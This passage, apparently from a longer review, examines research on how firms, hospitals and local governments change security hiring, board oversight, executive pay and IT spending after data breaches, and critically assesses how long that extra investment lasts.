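Breached firms became 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise at least one security job, and their likelihood of advertising at least one legal or public relations job rose by the same amount. But only the number of security advertisements measurably rose, by about 0.4 a month from an average of 3.7 before the breach. Bana and colleagues compared the two kinds of hiring within each firm and found that the security response was larger.

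The breaches probably caused the extra job advertisements. Demand for unrelated staff did not rise relative to the comparison group, and neither did demand for security staff after breaches that involved only lost paper files or portable devices. After hacks and card fraud, demand for security staff rose by 3.6 points. If the breached firms had simply been expanding, demand should have risen in all of these cases.

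Other parts of the study are less convincing. It compares breached and other firms over only two quarters before the breach, so an existing difference in trend would be hard to spot. Its category of security jobs includes database administrators and systems analysts, so some of the new staff may have been rebuilding damaged systems. The smaller rise in jobs that name a security skill, 1.6 points, is probably the safer estimate. Bana and colleagues report no response among manufacturers and other goods producers, but only about 64 of the breached firms were in that group, too few to rule one out.

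*Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), a working-paper version of the research, reports that firms hired public relations staff more quickly than security staff. The 2022 conference version groups public relations with legal jobs, and it reports that hiring for this group and for security were both strongest in the second quarter. The two results are compatible if firms hired lawyers later than press officers. The earlier finding is plausible because a firm needs someone to answer journalists on the day it announces the breach, while a new security post may have to wait for a review of what went wrong and for funding.

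Because of the delay, a study that stopped after one quarter would have found less than half of the 3.4-point effect on security jobs. Even six months was too short to show whether the effect was part of a slow build-up, the start of a lasting increase or the peak of a temporary one, because it was still growing when the period ended.

### The effect of public scrutiny

Bana and colleagues also examined whether publicity makes firms hire security staff. For each firm, they compared news coverage of the breach in the month it was announced with the average for the previous six months, and did the same separately for Google searches about it. They then split the breached firms into high-visibility and low-visibility groups, based on the size of the increase, and compared both groups with the same set of unbreached firms.

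The probability that a firm advertised a security job rose by 6.6 percentage points after breaches with high news coverage, about three times the overall effect, and by 6.0 points after breaches with high search interest. Advertising for legal and public relations jobs did not rise significantly in either group. After less visible breaches, advertising for both kinds of job rose slightly. Public attention therefore seems, surprisingly, to shift firms' response towards improving security rather than managing the legal and public relations consequences.

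The seriousness of a breach could explain both the coverage and the hiring, since serious breaches attract more attention and need more repair. Bana and colleagues respond that, once they leave out the 21 breaches of more than a million records, coverage has almost no correlation with the number of records exposed (0.09). This weakens the objection, but the number of records is only one measure of seriousness. A hack that exposes few records may still reveal years of neglect, which could both attract coverage and force the firm to build a security team. The firm might then have hired just as many people without the coverage. Bana and colleagues themselves call the evidence suggestive.

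If scrutiny does drive hiring, that supports Schuetz's argument about announcements on busy news days. Any pressure from headlines is also likely to weaken as journalists move on, so the hiring it causes would be hard to repeat in later years, even if the people already hired stay.

### Hospitals and symbolic security

Bana and colleagues' data miss outsourced work, but they doubt that this changes their findings much, because a firm that outsources its security still needs its own staff to deal with the supplier. Lee, Kim and Choi (2024) found that breached hospitals had 66% more employed IT staff and 57% more outsourced IT staff than similar hospitals without a breach, but they found no detectable rise in IT expenses.

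These differences are far larger than any in the job-advertisement study, but they do not show that breaches led hospitals to hire. Lee, Kim and Choi matched hospitals within the same year, which cannot establish whether the staff arrived before or after the breach. A hospital with a large IT department probably runs more systems that attackers can enter, and it may be better at noticing when they do, so the size of the department could help to explain the recorded breach. The finding on expenses also counts against large-scale hiring after a breach, since a two-thirds rise in the number of employees should appear in the accounts unless the hospital cut other IT spending.

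Hospitals also spend money on their image after a breach. Choi and Johnson (2019), in *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures*, found that breaches were associated with a 64% rise in advertising spending. The confidence interval is wide, so the direction is more credible than the size. Advertising may keep patients from leaving, but it doesn't fix the weakness that let the attackers in.

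Buying security products can be almost as ineffective. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied healthcare breaches and found that security technology did less to prevent them when organisations had adopted it symbolically. Bana and colleagues take their distinction between substantive and symbolic responses from this study. An organisation that buys a product to look legitimate to regulators, partners and customers only needs to tell them about the purchase, so it has little reason to pay for fitting the product to its own systems and training people to use it. For example, a hospital might install monitoring software before an inspection and never assign anyone to read the alerts.

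Such a purchase may even last, because renewing a licence every year is easy and cancelling it would look bad.

Even substantive investment may achieve less when it follows a breach. Bana and colleagues cite Kwon and Johnson (2014), who found that healthcare organisations' security investments reduced failures more, and at lower cost, when made in advance than when made in reaction to a failure. An organisation in a hurry may choose badly or concentrate on the attack it has just suffered. Shaikh and Siponen warn that correcting only the weakness behind the last breach protects only against attacks that use the same weakness.

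## The following years: boards, executives and pay

US listed companies must publish who sits on their boards, who runs the company and what the chief executive earns. Researchers have therefore been able to follow boards and executives for three to five years after a breach, compared with six months for hiring. Boards often change their structure after a breach, and the new structures last. The evidence that these changes prevent another breach is much weaker.

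*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model in which a firm already understands its cyber risk and has chosen how much to accept. In that model, a breach is bad luck, and a firm with enough money has no reason to change its policies afterwards. If boards do change them, it is presumably because they have learned that they misjudged the risk or because somebody is pressing them to act.

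### Risk oversight by boards

A presentation of the same research, by Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), gives the results year by year. The data cover 307 attacks on 224 US firms between 2005 and 2017, in which outsiders used hacking or malware to obtain personal information. To study governance and pay, the researchers kept only attacks that exposed financial information, such as card numbers. They compared the attacked firms with similar firms in the same industry, from three years before the attack year to two years after it.

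The table gives the changes at attacked firms relative to the others, in percentage points:

| | Year of the attack | One year later | Two years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board or committee explicitly monitors firm-wide risk | +16.3 | +17.2 | +29.2 |
| Committee with "risk" in its name | +9.4 | +13.1 | +17.9 |
| Bonus as a share of the chief executive's pay | −4.3 | −4.8 | −4.6 |
| Restricted shares as a share of pay | +8.4 | +10.3 | +11.2 |
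| Share options as a share of pay | −4.3 | −7.2 | −9.4 |

Averaged over the whole period, attacked firms became 19 percentage points more likely to have explicit oversight of risk. Nearly all of this increase came from assigning oversight to a committee, and oversight by the board as a whole hardly changed. The increase was far larger than the rise of about two points in the probability of advertising a security job, and it was still growing when the study ended.

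The growth doesn't show that boards were giving security more and more attention. A board has to decide to create a risk committee, but the committee then continues unless the board abolishes it. If some firms create one in the year of the attack, a few more do so in each later year and none abolish theirs, the percentage will rise even if every committee spends less time on security than it did at first. Attention continues only if somebody puts security on the agenda of each meeting and the directors read the report and ask about it. Kamiya and colleagues' data show whether a committee exists, not what it discusses, and "firm-wide risk" also covers matters such as lawsuits and bad loans.

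Part of the rise may also be attacked firms catching up with their peers. Kamiya and colleagues found that firms without a risk committee were more likely to be attacked. They matched firms on size, debt, share performance and similar features, but not on whether they already had a committee. Fewer of the attacked firms therefore probably had one to begin with, and some would have added one anyway as such committees became common. This could explain a good part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

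Boards did have reasons to act. Firms whose boards already monitored risk lost about four percentage points less of their share value around the announcement, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. Attacked firms' credit ratings also fell relative to their peers', by about 0.3 of a step on the rating scale in the year of the attack and 0.75 of a step two years later. Lenders may therefore continue to put pressure on firms long after most share prices have settled.

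### Directors who understand IT

A committee can also meet regularly without understanding much of what it hears. Harvard Business Review (2026) cites a study of 239 directors on the cybersecurity committees of 62 firms. One director had formal education in the subject, five had training or a certificate, and 16 had relevant practical experience. *Inexpert Supervision* examined 1,000 randomly chosen proxy statements, the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote. Fewer than 15% of the companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise, while all disclosed one with financial expertise.

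Firms add very few directors with IT-related degrees after a breach. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a study of 3,811 US listed firms from 2010 to 2021, finds a statistically significant increase over two and three years, but the coefficient is only about 0.001 per breach. The paper is unclear about whether this is a share of the board or a number of directors. Roughly one breached firm in 110 added such a director if it is a share and a board has about nine members, or one in 1,000 if it is a number of directors.

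Even the larger figure is tiny, but so is the baseline, since only about 0.1% of directors in the sample had an IT degree. The measure also misses directors who learned about security at work, as most of the qualified directors in the Harvard Business Review article had. Breached firms may have recruited more of these directors, but this study could not detect them.

### Who loses their job

Replacing an executive is quicker and much more visible than retraining a board. *Learning from Digital Failures?* examines turnover from 2005 to 2016 among chief technology officers, or whoever did that job, at 1,807 large firms, 108 of which had at least one breach. It uses a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is at a given time if it hasn't happened yet, and compares each firm with itself at other times.

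After a breach, the estimated hazard of a firm replacing its technology chief was about ten times as high, with a range of about three to 39 times based on the standard error. The lower end of that range is easier to believe, because 4.7% of firms replaced theirs in an ordinary year, and a tenfold rise would mean that nearly half of breached firms did so within a year.

Firms were more likely to respond this way when their earnings were above their own past level or their industry's average. The researchers suspect scapegoating, since a firm that is doing well can replace one person and leave everything else alone. In an analysis they mention but don't report in detail, they also found that replacement didn't depend on how badly the share price reacted or on scrutiny by regulators. This counts against the idea that markets force firms to hold someone responsible.

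Chief executives seem safer. Tosun compared listed US firms that had 58 breaches between 2004 and 2019 with 111 similar firms and found no significant change in dismissals. The estimated chance of dismissal fell by 1.5 percentage points for the year of the breach and the year after, with a 95% confidence interval from a 10-point fall to a 7-point rise. Large companies dismiss only a few percent of their chief executives in a normal year, so a breach could double the risk without the change showing up in this study.

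Other research is similarly divided. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* lists Banker and Feng's 2019 study of chief information officers among the studies that found more turnover of top executives after breaches, although that study found no increase for chief financial officers. It also cites a 2021 study that found no increase for technology chiefs. Some of the disagreement probably comes from small samples and different job titles. In a post about their study, Banker and Feng warn that frequent turnover of top executives brings risks, and urge firms to take "real, not symbolic, actions".

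An executive interviewed for *Learning from Digital Failures?* said their company replaced its technology chief after a breach. The successor made many changes across the company but left after nine months, and the next two didn't stay long either. The executive wasn't sure that anything had really changed. A new chief may well start a serious security programme, but someone has to keep supporting it, and the company could drop it each time a chief leaves.

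### How the chief executive is paid

Kamiya and colleagues found no significant change in chief executives' total pay, but its composition changed. For a chief executive earning $10 million a year, the average effects would be $500,000 less in bonuses, $660,000 less in share options and about $1 million more in restricted shares, which they can't sell for some years.

Such a change is meant to discourage risk-taking. An option gains value when the share price rises, but once the price is low enough to make the option worthless, its holder loses nothing more from a further fall, whereas a holder of restricted shares does. Kamiya and colleagues conclude that boards came to see their firms as more exposed to risk and wanted less of it.

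But these results don't link pay to security. A chief executive who wants a safer share price could pay for better monitoring, or could cancel an ambitious new product and leave the network as it was. The new pay structure lasted for the three years the study covers, and the cut in bonuses stayed nearly constant. Pay is less likely than a committee to continue by default, because boards set it every year, but they usually start from the previous year's package.

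An earlier version of Tosun's research, written with Daniele Bianchi, used data on 41 breached companies from 2004 to 2016. Warwick Business School announced that it showed chief executives were more likely to get a pay rise after a cyberattack. Bianchi said firms were "investing more in the existing CEO" to address possible structural flaws.

The later version, with 58 breaches, shows how misleading that is. It compares average pay in two periods, from eight to four years before the breach and from four to eight years after it:

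| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breached firms | $14.0 million | $12.2 million | −$1.7 million |
| Comparison firms | $10.5 million | $8.5 million | −$2.0 million |

Average chief executive pay fell in both groups, but by about $260,000 less at the breached firms than at their peers. Tosun's regression, which uses different years and adjusts for differences between firms, gives a gain relative to peers of $2.2 million over five years, with a confidence interval from about $0.1 million to $4.3 million. Over three years, it shows no significant change in total pay, which agrees with Kamiya and colleagues. Tosun acknowledges that breached firms didn't substantially change their pay policy.

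The other long-term findings are just as fragile. Warwick Business School reports that breached firms paid lower dividends for up to five years, but the later version of the study measures only whether a firm paid any dividend. The probability of paying one fell by 6.3 percentage points over five years, equivalent to fewer than four firms out of 58. Research spending fell by 0.3% to 0.4% of assets, but this result is significant only at the 10% level.

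Tosun tested nine outcomes over three periods each, for a total of 27 tests. Seven were significant at the 10% level, compared with about three expected by chance. That suggests something changed, but the seven results overlap heavily, because the five-year period includes the three-year one and total pay includes incentive pay. The five-year results also cover fewer breaches than the full sample, since the data end in 2019 and a third of the breaches happened in either 2014 or 2019. The sample is large enough to show that breached firms probably became somewhat more careful with cash, but too small to support precise claims about what happened five years later. The data also include no measure of security spending.

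### Whether the changes prevent another breach

*Learning from Digital Failures?* found that, besides replacing technology chiefs, breached firms were about five times as likely as before to sell a subsidiary in a different industry from their own. That estimate comes from the full sample of 8,760 firms, of which only 180 had a breach.

Selling a business is a plausible response to a security failure, because businesses in unrelated industries tend to run different IT systems with different habits. That makes it hard for their owner to set one standard for all of them, and each adds places where an attacker can get in. After its breach in 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that collected and analysed personal data, sold its direct marketing, forensic DNA and shareholder services businesses. It later gained a reputation for handling data well.

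The researchers tested the effect on repeat breaches with 217 firms for sales and 140 for technology chiefs. The confidence intervals here follow from the published standard errors:

| Response | Estimated change in the hazard of another breach | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling an unrelated subsidiary | 58% lower | 83% lower to 7% higher |
| Replacing the technology chief | 32% higher | 76% lower to about seven times as high |

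The evidence that selling subsidiaries works is suggestive, as the result is significant only at the 10% level. It is unclear whether replacing the technology chief works, because the confidence interval runs from serious harm to a benefit larger than the one estimated for selling subsidiaries. The usual summary, that selling works and replacement doesn't, therefore goes too far on replacement.

The first result could also arise because any later breach at a sold subsidiary counts against the buyer, so the seller's record improves even if nobody's data is safer. The researchers adjusted for firm size and number of business segments, which should remove some of this effect, but they didn't know whether attackers had breached the unit that a firm sold. Firms were also more likely to sell when their earnings had fallen below their past level, so some of these sales may have been mainly for financial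 reasons.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* makes a stronger claim for directors with IT degrees. Firms that had added them over the previous three years suffered fewer breaches, which the paper presents as proof that firms learn. The unit of measurement is unclear, so adding one such director could mean anything from about 7% to 60% fewer breaches.

The bigger problem is how few of these directors there were. If they made up 0.1% of directors on boards of about nine, they appear in only around 200 of the study's 22,106 yearly observations. Phishing breaches occurred in 0.3% of all observations, so fewer than one would be expected in a group of 200. Finding none would be almost no evidence that the directors made a difference, however small the p-value. The results are also hard to reconcile, because boards with more IT graduates had no fewer malware attacks, but boards that had recently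 added IT graduates had fewer.

The two studies even reach opposite results on whether a breached firm is more likely to be breached again. In *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, each past breach is associated with about 0.08 more breaches a year, four times the average rate. In *Learning from Digital Failures?*, a breach in the previous three years is associated with a hazard of another breach about 65% lower. Neither figure is a clean measure of improvement. The first study compares firms with one another, and some firms are more attractive to attackers year after year. The second compares each firm with itself, and a firm with only one breach in twelve years looks as if it has learned because the years after that breach are, by definition, free of breaches.

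### What companies have to disclose

Until recently, researchers had to work out who was responsible for a company's security from scattered documents. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cyber risk, which committee is responsible, how it learns about the risks, and which managers handle them and with what expertise. The same rules introduced the reports of material breaches that Block studied. The SEC had also proposed making companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, but dropped this from the final rules. New York's financial regulator went further, also in 2023, and, as *Inexpert Supervision* notes, required boards to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it.

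These descriptions let an investor check whether a breached company created a committee, whether it still exists three years later, and whether the head of security reports to it. The rules don't require companies to say how much they spend, how long the committee discussed security or whether it turned down a request for more staff. A company whose directors have lost interest in security can repeat last year's description, which may still be accurate.

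Counting security terms in annual reports doesn't reliably show whether a firm has kept up its investment. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* measures a firm's "cybersecurity culture" by how often terms such as "encryption" and "hacker" appear in its annual report, and finds slightly more of them where boards include IT graduates. But a breach can raise the count by itself, because the firm has an incident to describe and its lawyers have a reason to warn investors about another. The SEC has also urged companies since 2011 to spell out their cyber risks, as Tosun notes, so reports would have grown longer without any breach. If a firm writes less about security a few years later, it may have lost interest or just settled its lawsuits.

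The 2023 rules should still make longer studies possible, because they apply equally to firms with and without breaches. But the gap that Kamiya and colleagues found may narrow if companies that were never breached set up committees to have something to describe in their disclosures.

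## Years two to five: whether the extra investment remains

A breached company can keep its new risk committee for years without hiring any more security analysts, so researchers have to measure the investment itself again after the first year to find out whether it lasts. Few have done so. In the best study, organisations hit by ransomware still had broader protection than their peers two to three years later, but it is unclear whether that lead was growing or shrinking.

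### Security products two to three years after an attack

Hajizada and colleagues started with 102 US organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. They paired each with an organisation in the same narrow industry that had a similar number of employees and no known attack. They compared the two groups' installed security products in 2018, before the attacks, and in 2022.

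The researchers concentrated on the range of protection rather than the number of products. Their main scale uses the five functions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. An organisation scores a point for each function in which it has at least one product. Antivirus software, for example, counts towards detection. The researchers also counted how many of 12 product categories each organisation covered, and how many of four core categories, such as firewalls and login management.

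| Average per organisation | Attacked: 2018 to 2022 | Not attacked: 2018 to 2022 | Estimated excess in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security functions (out of 5) | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core categories (out of 4) | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All categories (out of 12) | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Total products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 1.51 (not significant) |

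The attacked organisations gained an average of 0.88 functions, and their peers gained 0.42. In the regression, the difference is 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.81. This is equivalent to about half of the attacked organisations each adding one function they would otherwise have lacked. Nearly half of the attacked organisations' gain would have happened anyway, and even afterwards they covered, on average, fewer than half of the five functions.

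The result for total products is compatible with anything from a small fall to about three extra products per organisation. The number of products varies so much between organisations that this sample is too small to show whether attacks affect it.

Since the lead in functions existed in 2022, the response lasted at least until then. But a single later measurement fits very different paths. In this invented example, an organisation attacked in 2020 has an excess of 0.47 functions in 2022 whichever path it follows:

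| Path | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spike with a half-life of one year | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Lasting step | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Slow build-up | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The effect had a year longer to fade in the 2019 victims than in the 2020 victims, so comparing the two groups is a crude check on whether it lasts. Hajizada and colleagues found broadly the same patterns in both. If the excess halved every year, it should have been about 0.28 functions for the 2019 victims and 0.57 for the 2020 victims. But the paper counts only 36 attacks in 2019 and 68 in 2020 (which add up to 104, not 102). The standard error of the difference would therefore be roughly 0.36, so even decay that fast could have gone unnoticed.

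The database also has records for 2020, but the researchers left them out because they couldn't tell whether a record from that year came before or after an attack in the same year. For organisations attacked in 2019, though, the 2020 records should mostly come after the attack. They would provide a second post-attack measurement and allow a first rough estimate of the extra investment's half-life.

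Installed products are also a poor measure of spending. The database contains no prices, and one package covering three functions may cost less than three separate products.

Organisations tend to keep security products by default, because replacing them means connecting new software to old systems and retraining staff. Attacked organisations also moved towards the largest suppliers and towards "platform" suppliers, which sell several kinds of security product. An organisation that has built its defences around one such supplier may renew the contract every year long after its directors have stopped thinking about the attack. Renewals help it keep a promise to invest, but they don't prove that its directors are still concerned about security.

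The supplier result calls for caution. In 2022 the attacked organisations reportedly had an average of 7.57 products from the five largest suppliers but only 6.51 security products in total. These figures can't both be right if they cover the same products. In another version of the paper, Hajizada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the larger suppliers' products were any better.

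### Local governments' IT budgets

Local governments publish their budgets, so researchers can look at spending instead of products. In *Municipal Cyber Risk*, Jensen and Paine (2023) studied 153 ransomware attacks on US local governments between 2013 and 2020. They took the attacks from the same Temple University list that Hajizada and colleagues used, matched each government with a similar one, and collected IT spending by hand from budgets posted online.

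After an attack, IT's share of total spending rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to the matched governments. Most of these governments spent between 1% and 4% of their budget on IT, so the share grew by between 6% and 23%. Comparing the attacked governments with themselves over time showed a similar rise of 0.17 points. Governments with more debt raised the share by less, perhaps because they had less money to spare.

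It is less clear that they spent more dollars on IT. The estimated change in IT spending is a rise of about 10%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 12% to a rise of 38%. IT's share can also rise when a government cuts other spending. And IT includes much more than security, so some of any increase may have gone on new computers or a new payroll system.

Celeny and colleagues cite Jensen and Paine's municipal study for a fall in borrowing costs over 24 months, but that period applies only to the bond data. For IT budgets, Jensen and Paine average all the years they could find after an attack, so a large rise that lasted one year could look the same as a small one that lasted five.

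The cost of recovery may also inflate the average. In May 2019 attackers took most of Baltimore's servers offline and demanded $76,000 in bitcoin. The city refused, took until September to recover, and spent $10 million restoring its IT. If a city records such a bill as IT spending, its IT share jumps for a year even if it changes nothing afterwards.

The bond prices provide some indirect evidence of lasting improvement. Yields on the attacked governments' bonds barely reacted at first, but over the two years after an attack they fell by 0.12 to 0.17 percentage points relative to their peers'. Jensen and Paine attribute this to investors gradually coming to see these governments as safer because the governments had spent more on IT. People who lend for ten years have good reason to care whether improvements will last. However, the fall was 0.24 points for attacks before 2018 and only 0.01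 points for later ones, and Jensen and Paine have no clear explanation for the difference.

They also tested whether hearing about someone else's breach makes a government spend more. In four states, each additional company breach in a county was associated with a rise of 0.085 points in the county government's IT share. But that model ignores general changes from year to year. When they accounted for both these changes and lasting differences between counties, the estimate was slightly below zero. Recorded breaches and IT budgets probably both grew between 2008 and 2021, which would be enough to produce the first result.

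### Hospital staff and security ratings

At first sight, California's hospitals show a much larger and more lasting response. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, report hospitals' average spending on IT staff:

| | 2012 | 2016 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals with a breach | $7.23 million | $13.30 million | 84% |
| Other hospitals | $2.19 million | $2.72 million | 24% |

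Lee and Choi give the growth rates as 184% and 124%, but those are the 2016 figures as percentages of the 2012 ones.

These averages are not adjusted for differences between the hospitals. About 61% of the observations in the breached group came from teaching hospitals, compared with 7% in the other group, and a few large teaching hospitals that expanded their IT departments could account for much of the gap. The breached group also includes each hospital's years before its breach, so a hospital breached in 2015 may have done most of its hiring before that year. About two thirds of the breaches were thefts, often of laptops or desktop computers, and a hospital has more reason to respond to a theft by encrypting its machines than by doubling its IT staff.

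The breached hospitals' other IT costs, such as equipment, leases and purchased services, grew by 87%, compared with 79% at the other hospitals. So the two groups differed mainly in staff, where a lasting response to breaches should appear. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't make up for not knowing when the hospitals added the staff.

Lee and Choi's main analysis follows hospitals year by year, but it measures productivity. They found no significant change in the three years after a breach. The average breached hospital therefore probably didn't become too poor to pay for better security, although some may have.

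Security ratings exist for every month, so they could show what happened after each breach. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) used BitSight ratings of 588 hospitals, 257 of which had a breach between 2014 and 2019. Over those years, the hospitals' average rose from 592 to 637 points, while the average for Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, rose from 613 to 647, so the gap narrowed from 21 points to 10.

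Even the narrowing of about 11 points is uncertain, because its margin of error is about 15 points if the two years' estimates are independent. It also covers hospitals with and without breaches, so a more precise estimate still would not show a response to breaches. Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings* notes that Johnson was an early adviser to BitSight and held options for that work.

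Choi and Johnson did study breaches, but their aim was to predict them. To keep the effects of a breach out of the prediction, they replaced each breached hospital's ratings for the 12 months after the breach with its rating from the month before. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the period in which a response would begin.

Researchers could use the same data to trace ratings after a breach, but BitSight's rating partly reflects a company's record of breaches, so a breach can lower it directly. If that penalty fades with time, the rating will rise again even at a hospital that has done nothing to improve its security.

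### More spending and fewer new projects

Wang and colleagues found that breached firms spend more intensively on IT but start fewer new projects, which helps to explain where any lasting increase in spending might go. They attribute the investment to learning from failure, and the drop in new projects to "threat rigidity", the tendency of organisations under threat to become more cautious and resist change. Firms with a strong culture of quality raised their IT spending more, and firms that highly valued innovation cut new projects less.

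Maintaining existing systems costs money every year, so an increase of this kind could easily last, but it doesn't necessarily improve security. A hospital that postpones replacing a twenty-year-old records system will pay more to protect it, and its accounts would show higher IT spending for years, yet it may end up less safe than if it had replaced the system.

Firms may also cut research spending after a breach. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Data Breach Disclosures on R&D*, studied 355 listed US firms with 928 disclosed breaches between 2004 and 2024. They compared research and development spending before a disclosure with spending over the following two to five years (3.9 years on average). Spending fell by about 3 percentage points of sales, from a typical 11%, and fell further in high-technology firms.

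A cut of more than a quarter that lasts nearly four years would be remarkable, and the model gives reason to doubt it. In its most detailed version, the effect depends on a firm's industry, marketing costs and market value. For a firm with average values of all three, the published coefficients imply that research spending falls by about 24 percentage points of sales. That is more than twice what such a firm spent on research to begin with, so the result is impossible unless the researchers rescaled some of the variables first.

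Other studies don't agree on the direction either. Tosun found a much smaller fall, while the study UCCS describes found that firms usually responded to repeated breaches by raising spending on research, advertising or both. A fall in research spending would not show that the money went to security, because a firm might instead spend it on lawyers or hold it in reserve.

### How long attention lasts

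The only direct estimate of how quickly concern fades is much more pessimistic. ManageEngine, which sells IT management and security software, surveyed 700 IT and security leaders in the US and Canada in July 2026 for *The Psychology of Being Breached*. All of them had experienced a security incident or breach. They reported how long the increased attention to security had lasted:

| Duration | Share of respondents | Running total |
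| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than one month | 4% | 4% |
| One to three months | 40% | 44% |
| Four to six months | 40% | 84% |
| More than six months | 8% | 92% |
| Permanently | 8% | 100% |

For 84%, then, it was over within six months. The median is the point at which attention had faded at half of the organisations. By the end of the third month it had faded at 44%, so the median lies 6 percentage points into the next group, which contains 40%. If the answers in that group are spread evenly between three and six months, then

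median = 3 + (6 / 40) × 3 = 3.45 months

or about three and a half months. Spreading them between four and six months instead would give 4.3.

ManageEngine calls this the "post-breach half-life", but attention didn't fade at the steady rate a half-life implies. With a half-life of three and a half months, about 18% of organisations would have lost interest within the first month and about 70% within six months. The actual figures were 4% and 84%. Attention seems to hold for a month or more, drop quickly over the next few months, and continue at a small minority of organisations.

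None of this shows that budgets fall after three and a half months. Security leaders were recalling how other people in their organisation had behaved, and someone who feels ignored may remember the attention as shorter than it was. The survey covers incidents of any size and has no comparison group. ManageEngine also has an interest in the finding, since its customers want security to get more attention.

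Spending can also continue after attention fades. A board that cares about security for only three months may approve a three-year contract in that time, and the contract will run even if nobody mentions the breach again. The survey results suggest this. Only 8% of respondents said security had become a permanent priority, but 26% said their organisation had made broader, long-term improvements. Another 30% reported targeted improvements, and 44% reported no structural or strategic change.

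Still, three and a half months is short compared with the work that follows a breach. In Bana and colleagues' job-advertisement data, a breach's effect on security hiring was still growing in the second quarter. If both findings are right, many organisations are still recruiting after their leaders have moved on to other matters. Anything that needs a second decision, such as renewing a temporary post or paying for the next stage of a project, is then at risk.

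Hospitals' purchasing shows a similar pattern. *Vendor selection in the wake of data breaches* (2024) found that a breach's effects on how hospitals choose suppliers were short-lived and depended on the breach's scale. The effects were weaker where a hospital and its supplier had worked together for longer. This is one of the few studies to observe fading directly. It is consistent with Hajizada and colleagues' finding that products stayed in place, because a hospital can stop worrying about breaches when it chooses new suppliers and still keep the products it bought when it was worried.

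Asking the same organisations every year would be far better than relying on memory. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) does this with medium and large businesses and high-income charities. Fieldwork began in 2021, and the fifth round's results appeared in February 2026. An organisation that reported a serious incident in the first round and stayed in the survey would have four later measurements, enough to estimate a half-life and test whether it fits the decline.

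The survey mainly covers policies and processes, so it can better show whether an organisation still tests its backups than how much it spends on them. It is designed to link those practices to later incidents, but the 2026 report was mainly meant to detect changes between rounds. In *Closing the resilience gap*, ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, interprets the latest results as showing a tendency towards reactive security. That general tendency does not show how long the reactions last.

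### Neglect or sensible adjustment

If the extra investment does fade, that may be reasonable. Hajizada and colleagues describe a 2002 model in which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that a firm's best level of security spending can leave it well short of full protection, because each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. A firm that overspends in the months after a breach should therefore cut back.

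Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that a firm unsure of its risks may do well to hold back part of its security budget until an incident shows where it needs the money. Suppose a control costs $100,000 a year and prevents a breach that would cost $1 million. The firm thinks there is a 15% chance that attackers are interested in it, in which case they will succeed every year until it buys the control. Otherwise they will never attack.

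Buying the control at once costs $200,000 over two years. If the firm waits, its expected loss in the first year is $150,000, which is 15% of $1 million. By the second year it knows whether it is a target and buys the control only if it is, at an expected cost of $15,000. Waiting is therefore cheaper, at $165,000, even though the control would have cost less than the expected loss in the first year.

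But if this argument is right, the new investment will last. A firm that has learned that attackers are interested should keep buying the control every year unless the attackers lose interest or something better replaces it.

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's 2009 model of the "iterated weakest link" gives a better justification for spending that fades. In their model, a defender has several possible weak points and doesn't know which one attackers will find easiest. The attackers exploit the weakest point, the defender repairs it, and the attackers move on to the next. When the defender is uncertain enough, repairing weak points in turn costs less than protecting all of them in advance. Spending then rises after each breach and can fall once the repair is finished.

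The model could also help distinguish adjustment from neglect. If a firm repairs its weak points properly, its next breach should come through a different one. Suppose attackers enter a hospital's network with a stolen password, and the hospital responds by requiring a second login step. If attackers get in two years later through a flaw in a supplier's software, the hospital may have been investing sensibly, but if they use another stolen password, on an account that nobody had moved to the new system, the hospital didn't finish introducing the second step.

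Both arguments assume that a control works as well after a breach as before one. Kwon and Johnson's results suggest that it works less well afterwards, because healthcare organisations did better when they invested in advance, though organisations that invest early may simply be better run. In the example above, suppose that a control bought in a hurry prevents only half of the breaches. A firm that is a target then pays $100,000 for the control and still expects to lose $500,000, which raises the expected cost in the second year from $15,000 to $90,000. Waiting costs $240,000 over two years, compared with $200,000 for buying at once. The figure of one half is invented, but a modest loss of effectiveness is enough to reverse the conclusion.

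The models also include only the firm's own losses. Hajizada and colleagues cite Ross Anderson's 2001 argument that firms invest too little when other people bear part of the losses from a breach.

Also, few firms are likely to make this kind of calculation. Research cited by Hajizada and colleagues found that firms often invested in security to meet compliance duties, and learned how well the investment worked in an ad hoc, largely reactive way. Another study they cite found that information security managers in Finland tended to buy what other firms bought. A firm that never checks whether a control works has no sound basis for deciding that it can spend less.

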